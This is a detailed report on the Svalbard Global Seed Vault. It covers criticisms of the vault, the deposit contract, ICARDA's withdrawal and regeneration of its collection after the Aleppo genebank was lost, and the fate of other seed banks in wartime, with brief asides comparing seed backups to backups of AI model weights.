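The best-known objections come from farmers' movements and opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops. Meshaka (2024) collects them in *Pro-GMO multinationals indirectly manage the Svalbard seed bank*, written for the French news site Inf'OGM. His article is a polemic and gets some facts wrong. For example, he writes that ICARDA deposited its seed in 2011 because of the fighting, but most of it had arrived in peacetime. Still, his complaints about control, money and farmers deserve separate answers because some are stronger than others.

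Meshaka's main charge is that seed and chemical companies have power over the vault through the Crop Trust. The Trust's donors include Syngenta, Bayer and DuPont-Pioneer, and he names board members with links to the Gates Foundation and to Limagrain, a French seed company. He fears that industry could request seed from the vault and base patents on it.

The contract is a good answer to that fear. Neither the Crop Trust nor its donors can withdraw a box, and the ministry would break clause 4.1 if it gave them one. Companies have little reason to try, because they can request samples of the same accessions from the genebanks that deposited them. Norwegian law also bars GM seed from the vault, as Meshaka himself notes.

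Funders do influence which seed gets to Svalbard. Many genebanks can't afford to multiply and ship their collections, and the Crop Trust picks projects to support. Of the 21 genebanks that made their first deposit in 2024, 18 had help from a project that the Trust runs with Norwegian money. The Trust's own representative also chaired the advisory panel for a decade, so the critics had reason to ask who was supervising whom. But Meshaka gives no example of a donor steering the choice towards its own products, and the new depositors in 2024 were mostly public institutes, universities and small organisations in poorer countries.

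Meshaka says that the Gates Foundation gave Svalbard about $30 million over six years from 2007, while donors had given the Plant Treaty's Benefit-sharing Fund, which supports farmers and genebanks in developing countries, only $11 million for projects announced in 2023. The comparison is weak. Norway paid for the building, and NordGen's work there costs a few hundred thousand euros a year, so most of a $30 million grant can't have gone into running the vault. The money more likely paid for growing and shipping seed in many countries, which is closer to what the fund does. The fund has also begun to pay for deposits. NordGen's *The Seed Vault opened for its 70th seed deposit* credits the fund with bringing in Burkina Faso and Niger in June 2026.

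The complaint about farmers is harder to dismiss. Researchers collected much of the seed from farmers' fields. Via Campesina, an international farmers' movement that Meshaka quotes, argues that companies can then obtain it from genebanks, breed new varieties and claim exclusive rights over them, while the farmers who developed the originals get little or nothing. Companies could also read the genetic sequence of a sample and base a patent on it without using the seed again. Asdal thinks the vault may help keep seed in the public domain, because depositors must make theirs available to others. But those others include the companies, so this doesn't answer the objection. The vault didn't cause the problem and couldn't solve it by changing its own rules. Governments would have to change the terms on which genebanks hand out seed, or what patent offices accept.

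Farmers also have little say in how the vault works. Meshaka points out that they have no direct representation in the Crop Trust. Individual growers who offer seed to the vault are told to find a genebank that will take it, and NordGen has heard from some who could not find one. Organisations of growers and indigenous peoples may deposit seed if they keep a proper collection. The Cherokee Nation, the Parque de la Papa in Peru and the Seed Savers Network in Kenya have deposited seed this way, but non-governmental organisations own less than 1% of the samples.

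Seed that farmers resow each year keeps adapting to new pests and weather, while frozen seed does not, so the vault could never replace farmers' own seed saving. Its operators don't claim that it does. The main risk is that governments and donors find it easier to fund a famous building than thousands of small farms. Cutting the vault's funding would free too little money to help those farms much, but its fame may still influence where larger sums go.

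### When two bodies claim the same boxes

The critics worry about outsiders getting at the seed, but a dispute over who the depositor is would test the contract more severely. The agreement does not define "successor in title" or say how to prove that status. It does not list who may give instructions or require a second signature. NordGen identifies each depositor by name and by an institute code from an FAO register, which is enough when everyone agrees who runs the institute.

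So far such changes seem to have been uneventful. NordGen's list of depositors shows seven cases in which an institute's entry moved to another code, including cases in South Korea, Chile, Uganda and Sudan. Each stayed within one country and looks like an ordinary reorganisation. ICARDA's case was also simple, because it remained the same institute after it left Syria and NordGen just added a second code for its new location. No account of the withdrawals mentions a rival claim.

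Norway would face a harder case if a civil war produced two governments, each appointed its own director of the national genebank, and both directors asked for all the boxes. Or an occupying army might take over the building and keep the institute's name, staff list and letterhead, while the former director, in exile, asks for the seed. The former director might then have the better legal title despite no longer controlling the genebank.

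Arbitration might not help, because clause 7 covers disputes between the ministry and the depositor, and this dispute is over which claimant is the depositor. The two claimants have no arbitration agreement with each other. A Norwegian court might have to decide, and it would probably look to the law of the depositor's home country to determine who lawfully runs the institute. That law might itself be in dispute. For a state genebank, the answer could depend on which government Norway recognises. The ministry holding the boxes is part of the Norwegian government, so it could hardly act as a neutral custodian.

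The problem is somewhat different for an international centre, which holds its seed only as a trustee. A group that seized the centre's offices could not become the owner of the collection, but the Deposit Agreement does not give the Plant Treaty's governing body the right to name a new trustee or reclaim the boxes on the world's behalf.

The ministry's safest course would be to keep the boxes shut until the claimants agreed or a court ruled, because if it sent the seed to the wrong claimant, it would have nothing left to give the right one. The seed would be safe in the meantime, but nobody could plant it. The ministry has a year to make a return, but wars and court cases often last longer, and after that year it would be in breach of its contract with whichever claimant turned out to be the depositor.

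## The withdrawals and the regrowing of the collection

In September 2015 ICARDA's staff in Lebanon and Morocco arranged with NordGen to take the boxes back in batches, and the last batch left the vault four years later. The regrowing took longer because a packet from Svalbard holds a few hundred seeds, and ICARDA had more than 116,000 packets to regrow into a working collection.

### The Aleppo cold store was still running

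ICARDA's cold store near Aleppo was still working when ICARDA asked Svalbard to return its seed, although in the popular version of the story the war had already destroyed the seed bank. Norway's agriculture ministry called the genebank "still operative" in a statement quoted by Common Dreams, an American news site, and explained that conditions in Syria kept ICARDA from growing enough seed to meet demand. ICARDA complained about media reports that the genebank had stopped functioning.

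Similar reports continued for two years. In October 2016, Scientific American's *Syrian Seed Bank Gets New Home Away from War* reported that the cold store had last been inspected three months earlier and was intact. ICARDA's staff had lost access by then, so the inspection was probably part of the remote monitoring they continued until April 2017. In February 2017, ICARDA wrote that its 141,000 accessions in Aleppo were safe but that it could no longer regenerate or distribute them. That September, the Crop Trust still called the genebank "active yet inaccessible", but this may have been out of date because ICARDA had been unable to check for five months.

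In 2015 ICARDA could no longer use its seed, though the seed had not yet been lost. ICARDA supplied breeders and researchers with about 20,000 samples in an average year, according to Scientific American, and it could not do so while its staff were unable to enter the cold room. If the Deposit Agreement had released copies only after proof that the originals were destroyed, the copies would have stayed in the vault for years, because in 2020 ICARDA still had no information about the state of the cold rooms.

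### Three withdrawals in four years

The table gives the withdrawals as ICARDA counted them, next to the totals that other accounts usually quote.

| Withdrawal | To Lebanon | To Morocco | ICARDA's total | Usual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8,781 | 29,290 | 38,071 | 38,073 |
| 2017 | 19,891 | 34,465 | 54,356 | 52,451 |
| 2019 | 7,615 | 16,434 | 24,049 | 24,049 |
| All three | 36,287 | 80,189 | 116,476 | 114,573 |

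The Svalbard Global Seed Vault reported after the last withdrawal that all 116,484 samples had gone back. The usual totals are 1,911 lower because the sources' counts differ. Almost all of the difference comes from 2017, for which ICARDA counts 1,905 more samples than the Crop Trust. The other six are the net effect of a mismatch of eight samples in the total deposited and another of two samples in 2015.

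ICARDA's figure for 2017 is probably the better one. The Crop Trust published its count about a week after the withdrawal, in an announcement that gives 163 boxes in the text but 161 in a photo caption. ICARDA drew up its table crop by crop after the third withdrawal, and the table accounts for everything in the vault. This isn't proof, because the totals would also match if someone had worked out the 2017 column by subtraction. Neither count suggests that any seed was lost.

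New Lines Magazine reports that the first withdrawal took 128 of ICARDA's roughly 350 boxes. The seed reached Lebanon and Morocco in October 2015. The Crop Trust paid a little over $75,000 for the shipments in both directions in 2015 and 2017. These shipments carried about 115,000 samples, including the first fresh seed sent back to Svalbard, at a cost of roughly 65 cents a sample.

ICARDA probably spread the withdrawals over four years because it could not grow all the seed at once. It later regenerated about 30,000 samples a year. At that rate, the first batch was a little more than one year's work and the second a little less than two. Seed waiting to be planted was safer at −18 °C in Svalbard than at a station still building its cold rooms. Bread wheat, durum wheat, barley, chickpea and lentil made up nearly all of Morocco's share in 2015, while Lebanon began with faba bean, grasspea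 and wild relatives of wheat. About 40% of the barley and most of the medics, forage plants related to alfalfa, stayed in the vault until 2019.

Ali Shehadeh, who had run the genebank from Aleppo during the war, told the Crop Trust that the first withdrawal proved the seeds had stayed perfectly viable. This is weak evidence about storage over decades, because none of them had been in the vault for more than seven years.

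### Why Lebanon and Morocco

By 2012 ICARDA was already moving its genebank work to Morocco and Lebanon, according to Technology Times' *The new ICARDA Morocco genebank officially opens* (2022). It divided the collection by plant type. Morocco received cultivated wheat, barley, lentil and chickpea, which made up 69% of the samples from Svalbard. Morocco had more land for these crops, and ICARDA's breeders worked at the same site as the genebank. INRA, Morocco's national agricultural research institute, had offered the site. Lebanon received faba bean, grasspea, forage plants and most of the wild relatives.

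The wild plants went to Lebanon because they already grow there. Seed always escapes from a regeneration plot, and a wild relative of wheat that escaped where it isn't native could become a weed. ICARDA's Ahmed Amri explains in Crop Trust's *Regenerating Wild Crop Relatives in the Fertile Crescent* (2018) that in Morocco these plants would have had to grow indoors, which would have cost too much. ICARDA's station at Terbol, in Lebanon's Bekaa valley, can grow them in open fields. The valley also ranges from near-desert to high rainfall within a short distance, which suits plants with different needs.

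Zakaria Kehel, Amri's successor as head of genetic resources, also gave Nature Middle East (2020) more practical reasons. Experienced staff could move easily from Aleppo to Lebanon, the host governments helped with buildings and money, and many of the seed's users work in the region.

### From one packet to a full stock of wheat

Suppose a packet from Svalbard contains 500 seeds of a wheat landrace. Staff first decide how many to sow. ICARDA's written procedure for cereals requires at least 200 established plants for a landrace or a wild accession, because these are mixed populations and a small sample would miss their rarer genes. If one plant in fifty carries a particular gene variant, the chance that at least one of 200 plants has it is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. With 50 plants, it is about 64%.

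Some seeds never germinate and some seedlings die, so the number to sow is higher:

seeds to sow = plants wanted ÷ (germination rate × field establishment rate)

In *Regeneration and Characterization of Self-Pollinated Germplasm at ICARDA*, Tsivelikas gives an example with a germination rate of 85% and an establishment rate of 80%. At those rates, growing 200 plants takes 200 ÷ (0.85 × 0.80), or about 294 seeds. The packet of 500 is therefore enough for one full sowing and leaves about 200 seeds, too few for a second full sowing if the crop fails. A packet of 300 would leave almost nothing. The vault's packing rules aim for three regrowings from each packet, but at these rates that is realistic only for uniform breeding lines, which need far fewer plants.

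Staff let the packet warm to room temperature, count out the seeds, treat them with fungicide and put them in a paper envelope with a barcode that identifies the accession and its plot. If staff mix up two samples at this stage, the error may go unnoticed until somebody opens a packet years later.

Sowing starts in mid-November. Winter rain waters the plots, with irrigation as a backup, and winter varieties get the cold they need to flower. In Morocco the team tries to finish by mid-December, because wheat sown later is more exposed to Hessian fly, an insect that stunts the plants. Workers sow each accession by hand in two rows 2.5 m long and leave four empty rows before the next. The field must have lain fallow or grown legumes the year before, so that stray plants from an older cereal crop do not contaminate the sample.

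Wheat needs no other isolation, because its flowers pollinate themselves. Only 345 of the 75,934 cereal accessions in ICARDA's procedure need protection from foreign pollen. During the season, staff control the weeds and pull out plants that clearly do not belong. They have to be careful, because an odd-looking plant in a landrace may be part of its natural variation, and removing too many such plants would accidentally breed a new variety.

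When the grain is ripe, workers harvest each plot into its own labelled bag. They air-dry the plants to about 12% moisture, thresh and clean the seed, and fumigate it against insects. The seed then dries for six to eight weeks in a room at 15 °C and 15% relative humidity, until its moisture content is 5–8%. Staff also test it for germination and disease. Under ICARDA's procedure, staff schedule another regeneration for cultivated cereals once viability falls below 85% of its initial level, and for wild cereals once it falls below 75%.

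They then divide the harvest. The base collection gets 1,500 seeds in two sealed foil packets, and the active collection gets at least 1,500 in a plastic container. Another 750 go into a foil packet as the safety duplicate. The total is at least 3,750 seeds, or about 19 from each of the 200 plants. ICARDA expects 200 cereal plants to yield enough for all three stores, so a wheat accession can in principle go from one small packet to a full stock in a single season.

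### Crops that need cages, and crops that need bees

Faba bean is harder to regrow because insects carry its pollen from plant to plant. On average, 35% of its seed comes from such crosses, with a range of 8% to 84%, according to *Faba bean*, a guideline that Street, Ismail and Rukhkyan wrote at ICARDA in Aleppo in 2008. Two accessions grown side by side in the open would gradually merge, so the guideline recommends planting them at least 500 m apart or under insect-proof mesh. Spacing them out is impractical for a large genebank, because a thousand accessions on a 500 m grid would take up about 250 km².

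Terbol therefore grows its faba bean and grasspea in 40 mesh cages, each 24 m by 16 m, that keep all insects out. Faba bean can fertilise itself, so it still sets seed, but the resulting inbreeding weakens the plants over the generations. Street and colleagues advise staff to avoid this by crossing plants of the same accession by hand, or by giving each accession a small cage with its own pollinators. Both methods take a lot of labour, so a programme with thousands of accessions probably has to accept some inbreeding.

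Some forage plants, including certain clovers, cannot fertilise themselves, so they produce hardly any seed without insects. In 2018 Terbol had 184 smaller cages for these plants, which it stocked with bumblebees from a supplier in the Netherlands. It lost one shipment of live bees when Lebanese customs closed for a long weekend. Staff can put different species in the same cage but never two accessions of one species. If each cage held one clover, one vetch and one wild grasspea, Terbol could grow about 550 accessions a season in them, compared with many thousands for wheat.

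Wild relatives cause other difficulties. Many drop their seed as soon as it ripens, so workers tie mesh bags over the heads or grow the plants in pots under plastic. If only a few seeds exist, staff may have to break their dormancy with hormones, heat or sandpaper and raise the seedlings in dishes before potting them. Labels can be wrong too. Mariana Yazbek, who manages the Terbol genebank, told the Crop Trust that in some cases 30 to 40% of the samples her team received for multiplication were misidentified. Noticing these errors in the field takes years of experience with the plants.

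### Sites, staff and donors

ICARDA already owned the station at Terbol, in Lebanon, and had experience of the valley. Yazbek told New Lines Magazine that getting the genebank running still took five years and that her scientists "became architects, engineers, and interior designers". In the meantime they rented facilities from the American University of Beirut and leased land for crops such as wheat and lentil from its research farm a few kilometres away.

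The amount of land was modest. A wheat plot takes up about 7 m², including its share of the gaps and paths, so 20,000 plots need roughly 14 hectares, or twice that if half the land is resting or growing legumes. Labour was a greater burden, because workers had to sow, label, inspect and harvest every plot separately.

The new genebank at Terbol opened in September 2016. Scientific American put its capacity at 100,000 samples and that of ICARDA's first store in Rabat at 35,000. Together they were too small for the 141,000 accessions that were in Aleppo. ICARDA solved this by opening a larger permanent genebank in Rabat on 18 May 2022, almost seven years after the first withdrawal. Crop Trust's *New ICARDA Morocco Genebank Set to Open* (2022) describes cold rooms big enough for the entire collection, and Nature Asia's *Sowing a secure future beyond seed banks* gives a capacity of 100,000 samples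 in medium-term storage and 250,000 in long-term storage. The genebank held 95,000 accessions when it opened, according to Food Business MEA's *ICARDA furthers aim to fortify global crops with a new genebank*.

Amri told Scientific American that many of ICARDA's long-serving employees were close to retirement and did not move to Terbol. Others did, including Fawzi Sweid, who had joined in 1978. He spent two years teaching a younger colleague how to recognise and assess forage plants. ICARDA also hired and trained new curators in both countries. Without the people from Aleppo, it would have had the seed and the written procedures but few employees who had used them.

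The host countries also had to agree. ICARDA negotiated with the Lebanese government over the genebank and with INRA over the site in Morocco. ICARDA was still the same international centre under the Plant Treaty, so hosts and donors were dealing with an institution they knew.

Amri called funding the biggest challenge of the relocation. The European Union, the German development agency GIZ, CGIAR's genebank programme and the Crop Trust supported the work, and CGIAR's *Seeds for Life* (2022) also lists the Kingdom of Morocco as a supporter of the Rabat building. Shipping is the only item with a clear price, and it was probably one of the smallest expenses. Over more than ten years, the buildings, cages and field crews must have cost far more.

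Restoring an AI model from a copy abroad would involve nothing like sowing seeds, but ICARDA's experience suggests it would still take a site, money, a willing host and people who knew the system. The vault could fix little of what slowed ICARDA down, and a reserve of model weights could probably fix little of what slowed a model's restoration.

### Why four seasons' work became a fifteen-year plan

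ICARDA has regenerated more than 30,000 samples a year since 2016. It grew 9,603 of them at Terbol in 2017 and 14,244 in 2018, and most of the rest in Morocco. Only 83,702 accessions were available to users after the fourth harvest, in 2019, although regenerating 116,476 packets at 30,000 a year should have taken just under four seasons. Nature Middle East reported in 2020 that rebuilding the whole collection could take until 2030 or later.

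The staged withdrawals account for some of the delay. Before August 2019 ICARDA had taken only 92,427 samples out of the vault. The final 24,049 came out too late to produce fresh seed before 2020.

The yearly figure is also a count of samples grown, not accessions finished. Four seasons at 30,000 make at least 120,000 samples, well above the number withdrawn by then. Some accessions must therefore have been grown more than once, because a poor season or a tiny starting sample had left them short of seed. Terbol also grew samples for CIMMYT and the Millennium Seed Bank at Kew, in Britain, though the total may not include these.

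New Lines Magazine nonetheless reports that by 2020 ICARDA had regenerated everything it had retrieved from the vault. Its figure of over 140,000 accessions is too high, but ICARDA could plausibly have finished by then. After the 2019 harvest, it still had to regenerate about 8,700 of the earlier samples and the 24,049 new arrivals, a total of nearly 33,000, or about one season's work. The backlog would have been larger if some of the 83,702 available accessions had come from duplicates outside Svalbard, but probably not large enough to rule out finishing by 2020.

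The claim and the 2030 date are consistent if they refer to different goals. By September 2020 ICARDA had probably grown every accession from the vault at least once, but it did not yet have enough good seed of each one for the active collection, the base collection and the duplicates. It also had to restore some 25,000 accessions that had never been in Svalbard, and to keep sending out samples, which used up the stock it was trying to build. Cage space limited how fast it could regrow the species that need cages. Funding was also uncertain, and according to Nature Middle East the end date depends on it. ICARDA's procedure for cereals, which uses data up to December 2021, still described the rebuilding as under way.

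The work seems to have gone faster than planned after that. Crop Trust's *International Genebank for the Drylands, ICARDA, Lebanon and Morocco* says ICARDA restored its collection in less than ten years. It lists 152,223 accessions, more than Aleppo held in 2012. In March 2026 Kehel told SANA that no more than 2,000 samples were missing. These figures don't show how many accessions have a full stock in every store, so "restored" may mean less than the 2030 goal.

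Deliveries to breeders are a more practical test. ICARDA sent 5,312 samples to users outside CGIAR in 2020, during the pandemic, according to CGIAR's annual genebank report. The Crop Trust's later profile gives a figure of 20,500 samples a year, about the same as the average Scientific American reported.

### Fresh copies back in Svalbard

Under its arrangement with the vault and CGIAR's genebank programme, ICARDA is to send Svalbard a fresh duplicate of every regenerated accession. It sent the first duplicates in February 2017, before its second withdrawal.

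| Date | Fresh ICARDA samples in Svalbard |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | 15,420 |
| September 2017 | about 22,900 |
| October 2019 | 71,229 |
| September 2020 | 81,007 |
| February 2022 | 100,931 |
| Mid-2026 | at least 103,267 |

CGIAR's *Svalbard ‘doomsday’ vault receives additional ICARDA seed samples* gives the figure for 2022. The last row adds two deposits from 2026. News Ghana's *Arctic Seed Vault Hits 1.3 Million Samples in Historic 2026 Deposit* (2026) reports 1,164 samples in February, and Le360's *Morocco sends seed collection to the world’s largest crop vault in Norway* (2026) reports 1,172. Any deposits between 2022 and 2026 would raise the total. The Plant Treaty's Benefit-sharing Fund paid for the February deposit, according to the Crop Trust.

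ICARDA's collection was less protected during the withdrawals and regrowing. For a few weeks in 2019, after the last old boxes had left and before 28,500 fresh samples arrived on 14 October, the vault held only about 42,700 ICARDA samples, compared with more than 116,000 in 2014. By then ICARDA had fresh stocks in Lebanon and Morocco, and the gap would have been worse if it had withdrawn everything in 2015. But a fire in a store or a field could still have destroyed accessions that then had no copy in the Arctic.

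The backup is still incomplete. CGIAR's 90% target would put about 137,000 of ICARDA's 152,223 accessions in Svalbard. The 103,267 samples in the table are 68% of the collection, a smaller share than ICARDA had in the vault when it lost its Aleppo genebank.

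## What was lost in Syria and at other seed banks hit by war

ICARDA never got its original seed back from Aleppo. Looters and vandals wrecked the genebank, but for several years ICARDA did not know whether any of the seed still existed. It now puts its permanent losses at no more than 2,000 accessions, a small number for such a disaster. Most other seed banks in war zones had far less of their seed abroad, and some still don't know how much they have lost.

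### The end of the collection at Tel Hadya

ICARDA's remote monitoring ended in April 2017, nineteen months after its staff lost access to the site. In 2020 ICARDA knew only that at least two armed groups had occupied the premises. It expected that long power cuts had harmed the seed, even if nobody had touched it.

In March 2026, Zakaria Kehel, ICARDA's head of genetic resources, told the Syrian state news agency SANA that destruction, vandalism and theft had put the headquarters and its laboratories out of use, and that the entire collection of original samples was gone. He said the damage happened in the years before "liberation", meaning the fall of the Assad government in December 2024. The cold store was still intact in 2016, so it was probably destroyed between 2017 and 2024. SANA does not say who was responsible, and because former rebels now run the state, it has little incentive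 to ask whether rebels did it.

ICARDA's staff had saved some of the station's equipment as the fighting came closer. The Pulitzer Center describes a rushed operation, during power cuts, to remove computers, vital records, animals and instruments from the biotechnology laboratory. Its article does not specify what the records contained. Thieves took about 100 pickup trucks. Hassan Machlab, ICARDA's manager for Lebanon, says he has since seen ICARDA trucks in news footage of Islamic State fighters.

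Kehel also said ICARDA had moved its main herbarium to Lebanon. SANA explains the term as a collection of forage plants and grazing seed, but the Arabic word means a herbarium, so he probably meant the pressed specimens from Tel Hadya. His wording suggests that most of the 16,000 specimens survived, but he gave no number.

### How many accessions are gone for good

A loss of 2,000 accessions would be about 1.4% of the 141,052 that ICARDA held in mid-2012. SANA's report gives no cause. The figure seems to conflict with ICARDA's 2015 statement that its whole collection was secure abroad, but duplicates stored with partners can die, and ICARDA may have discovered that some were dead only when it tried to grow the older ones.

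As a rough check, the table compares ICARDA's own crop counts for its holdings in Syria in mid-2012 with those for its holdings in Lebanon and Morocco in April 2020.

| Crop group | Mid-2012 | April 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pea | 6,106 | 4,180 | −1,926 |
| Chickpea | 14,214 | 13,222 | −992 |
| Faba bean | 9,542 | 8,745 | −797 |
| Medics | 8,413 | 7,628 | −785 |
| Vetches | 6,147 | 5,736 | −411 |
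| Range and pasture plants | 5,860 | 5,773 | −87 |
| Lentil | 10,496 | 13,467 | +2,971 |
| Barley | 28,321 | 30,060 | +1,739 |
| Bread wheat | 14,101 | 15,023 | +922 |
| Clover | 4,584 | 5,478 | +894 |
| Nine other groups | 33,268 | 35,595 | +2,327 |
| Total | 141,052 | 144,907 | +3,855 |

Although ICARDA had 3,855 more accessions in 2020 than before the genebank fell, six groups had shrunk, by 4,998 accessions in total. At least that many old accessions were therefore missing in 2020, apart from any that staff had moved to another group after correcting a label. For the total to rise despite this, ICARDA must have gained at least 8,853 accessions that it had not held in Syria.

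The number of missing accessions could be higher, because additions can also hide losses within a group. The barley collection grew by 1,739 accessions, which could mean that none were lost and 1,739 were added, or that all 760 without a copy in Svalbard were lost and 2,499 were added. Determining which is closer to the truth would require a list of accession numbers, but ICARDA's table gives only one count per group.

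Peas are the clearest case of loss. In 2020 ICARDA held only 384 more pea accessions than the 3,796 it had stored in Svalbard, so most of the missing peas were probably among the 2,310 that had no packet in the vault. Clover had a smaller share of its accessions in Svalbard, only 40%, yet the collection ended up larger than it was in 2012. ICARDA must have obtained at least 3,633 clover accessions elsewhere, many of them likely from the emergency deposit in Turkey. ICARDA has no formal mandate for peas, which may be why it did less to replace them.

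These counts don't disprove Kehel's figure, because many of the accessions missing in 2020 may have returned since. ICARDA was still recovering seed from other genebanks then, and its total has grown by more than 7,000, to the 152,223 accessions in the Crop Trust's profile. If about 5,000 were missing in 2020 and no more than 2,000 are missing now, it has recovered some 3,000 in six years, which is plausible. Kehel may also have counted only accessions with no living copy in any collection. An archive of model weights should be much easier to audit, because a list of checksums would identify every missing or damaged file.

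### War reaches the replacement site

As New Lines Magazine points out, ICARDA's move to Terbol was a return to Lebanon, which a civil war had forced it to leave decades earlier. Some outsiders were uneasy about the move from the start. In a 2016 article about the new genebank, carried by BioEd Online, a seed specialist, van Slageren, wonders whether the Syrian war might spill over the border, which runs along mountains visible from the building.

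The danger eventually came from a different war, between Israel and Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese armed group. In October 2024 an article on the website of Food Tank, an American food organisation, reported that missiles had landed within 6 km of at least one of ICARDA's five facilities in the Bekaa valley. Earth Island Journal's *Refugee Seeds* later reported missiles landing that close to several of the facilities. Neither article reports a direct hit on the seed bank, but both report damage to electricity and water systems across the valley. The two accounts are not independent, since the same Lebanese-American botanist wrote both. Three of his cousins have worked for ICARDA.

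According to Earth Island Journal, all the seed at risk in the Bekaa was already backed up elsewhere, but the fighting badly disrupted field trials and regeneration. ICARDA employees lived in or near villages and refugee camps that missiles had struck, and Food Tank reports that workers had been advised to stay home or escape to the far north. A backup abroad does not help much when nobody can irrigate or harvest a plot, because the season's fresh seed is lost and staff have to sow the accession again from whatever stock is left.

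The botanist proposed a demilitarised zone 20 km across around every seed bank, guarded by UN peacekeepers. The strikes he describes would have fallen inside such a zone, but the warring parties would have to agree to it. He also recalls an earlier conflict in which attacks destroyed irrigation works in the valley just before harvest, which suggests the parties probably wouldn't agree.

A larger war followed in 2026. Hezbollah attacked Israel in March, and Israel responded with air strikes and a ground invasion. Swissinfo's *War and drought push Lebanon agriculture to breaking point* places most of the fighting in southern Lebanon and in the east, where the Bekaa is. Naharnet's *UN worried about impact of latest Lebanon war on agriculture* (2026) quotes a UN estimate that the war had burned, damaged or otherwise affected 56,000 hectares, more than 22% of the country's farmland. Ya Libnan's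 *U.N. “deeply concerned” about impact of war on Lebanon’s food supplies* (2026) reports that violence has decreased since a ceasefire in June, but that Israeli troops remain in part of the country and farmers have trouble getting fertiliser. These reports do not mention ICARDA's genebank, so its condition after this war is unclear.

ICARDA was best protected by having already divided the collection between two countries and by continuing to send fresh duplicates to Svalbard. Regeneration is the weak point, because if ICARDA lost the cages and fields at Terbol, it would still have copies of most of the seed it grows there but no comparable place to grow it.

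Lebanon's national genebank, a separate institution, is more exposed. Crop Trust's *Impact Brief 22 Lebanon* reports that the genebank resumed work quickly after the 2024 fighting but has not yet finished duplicating its seed in Svalbard.

### ICARDA's return to Syria

ICARDA and Syria's agriculture ministry launched their joint programme on 21 October 2025, ten months after Assad fell. Aly Abousabaa, ICARDA's director general, set out the plan at a consultation, according to the Indian farming magazine AgroSpectrum. The plan includes seed production, crop research, rangeland, sheep and goats, irrigation and a new "Research and Innovation Hub" at Tel Hadya.

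The rehabilitation of the genebank itself has progressed less than some news coverage implies. In March 2026, SANA described the rehabilitation as one of the most prominent steps Syria had taken with ICARDA. But two months later, SANA reported that the agriculture minister, Basel al-Suwaidan, had told the head of ICARDA's Syrian office that the building and its wrecked laboratories still needed repair. The minister also promised to review every unresolved issue between the ministry and ICARDA.

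In June, 22 Syrian specialists on a course that Japan helped fund visited the Tel Hadya research station to learn about seed multiplication and variety testing, Food Online reports. They also visited ICARDA's new Seed Health Laboratory in Aleppo, which helps Syria import seed free of pests and disease. ICARDA would probably need such a laboratory before it could bring back much of its collection.

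It isn't obvious that the collection should return to Syria. ICARDA now has working genebanks in two countries, with trained staff and breeders who use the seed, and moving the main collection back would undo much of that work. Another set of copies at Tel Hadya would serve Syrian breeders at less risk.

The best-publicised return of seed to Syria so far had little to do with ICARDA. On 26 October 2026 Syria's state agricultural research commission announced that it had received 231 accessions of bread wheat from the John Innes Centre, a British plant science institute. The headline of SANA's *استعادة 231 مدخلاً وراثياً للقمح السوري بالتعاون مع معهد بريطاني* (2026) describes all 231 as recovered Syrian wheat, but a longer SANA report shows that only five are of Syrian origin and the other 226 come from elsewhere in the Middle East and the Mediterranean. The longer report lists the Bekaa valley,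 in Lebanon, among the places where the five were collected, so perhaps only four came from within Syria's present borders.

Arthur Ernest Watkins, a Cambridge researcher, assembled the wheats from 32 countries between 1920 and 1930, before modern varieties displaced the old ones. They had been in Britain for about half a century when ICARDA was founded, so they don't replace anything the war destroyed. They may still be useful because they come with genetic data and detailed field measurements. The transfer took more than a year because the seed had to be multiplied and the shipment needed permits and plant-health certificates.

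Farmers will have to wait much longer. The head of the commission's cereals department told SANA that testing the wheats would take one or two years, conventional breeding about seven, and trials of any new variety another seven. He also complained that there is too little equipment and that many specialists have emigrated, leaving too few.

Some seed is returning by quicker routes. SANA reported in April 2026 that Syria had lost many local crop types because of the war, that the seed of others had become mixed, and that ICARDA and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization were helping to purify what remained. ICARDA has given the research commission about 200 kg of improved seed. According to SANA, staff at one station near Damascus plan to increase the pure seed of each approved wheat or barley variety from 10 kg to 50 kg. A state seed company will then multiply it, and farmers should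 receive it after five years.

Growers preserved other varieties without a genebank. Syria Direct describes how Longo Maï, a network of European farming cooperatives, grew Middle Eastern seed in northern Germany, where the weather nearly killed it. Some of that seed went to Buzuruna Juzuruna, a farm in the Bekaa that has collected more than 1,000 types. During the sieges of the Syrian war, women smuggled seed in from Lebanon in their clothes or in bags of thyme mix. Ibrahim al-Youssef, who had worked at the Bekaa farm as a refugee, returned to his village near Aleppo the day after the Assad government fell and now gives seed to his neighbours. Much of this seed is for vegetables and herbs. ICARDA's collection is mainly cereals, legumes and forage plants, so even a complete recovery would not have restored these varieties.

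### How other seed banks fared

The table compares ICARDA with other seed banks in recent wars. "Copies abroad" refers to the latest known status, which in some cases includes seed sent abroad after the damage.

| Seed bank | Size | Copies abroad | Destroyed or stolen | What has come back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICARDA, Tel Hadya | 141,052 accessions | 83% in Svalbard, 98% in all | All original seed, laboratories | All but 2,000 accessions at most |
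| Syria's national genebank | About 8,000 samples | Probably about 4,500 samples | Some supplies in 2024 | Main collection survived |
| Ukraine | 154,300 samples | 2% to 10% | No seed loss reported | No withdrawal reported |
| Sudan, Wad Medani | Over 17,000 accessions | 11% to just over 25% | Freezers, computers, unknown amount of seed | Nothing from Svalbard by March 2025 |
| Hebron, West Bank | 50 to 70 varieties or more | 21 varieties | Seed-multiplication unit | Nothing reported |
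| Al Qarara, Gaza | Not reported | None reported | The whole seed bank | Smaller stock in a tent |
| Iraq | Thousands of samples | Unknown | Most or all of it, in 2003 | Perhaps some, through ICARDA |
| Afghanistan | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown share, in 2002 | Some of the looted seed |

ICARDA had an unusually large share of its seed abroad before the disaster. Syria's national genebank came through the same war in better physical shape with far fewer resources. It left its main site in Douma, near Damascus, in 2012 and moved most of its samples to a cold room at an agriculture faculty. SANA reports that it had no suitable building and too little money at the time. The genebank has sent out about 5,400 samples as a backup. The head of the research commission says that ICARDA, itself a depositor at Svalbard, holds about 4,500 samples in black-box storage, which are probably part of the same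 backup.

### Ukraine's second site at home

Ukraine's government says the national seed collection is under direct threat but does not report any loss of seed, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Between 2% and 10% of the collection is abroad. Ukraine has moved a much larger share, 33% of the samples, to its own western regions.

This makes sense while the front line is far from the backup centre. Staff can test and regrow the seed there under their own law, without asking another government for anything. But both sites depend on the same state. If it collapsed or lost the west of the country as well, 2% or even 10% would be far too little to rebuild the collection.

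### Sudan's rescue after the looting

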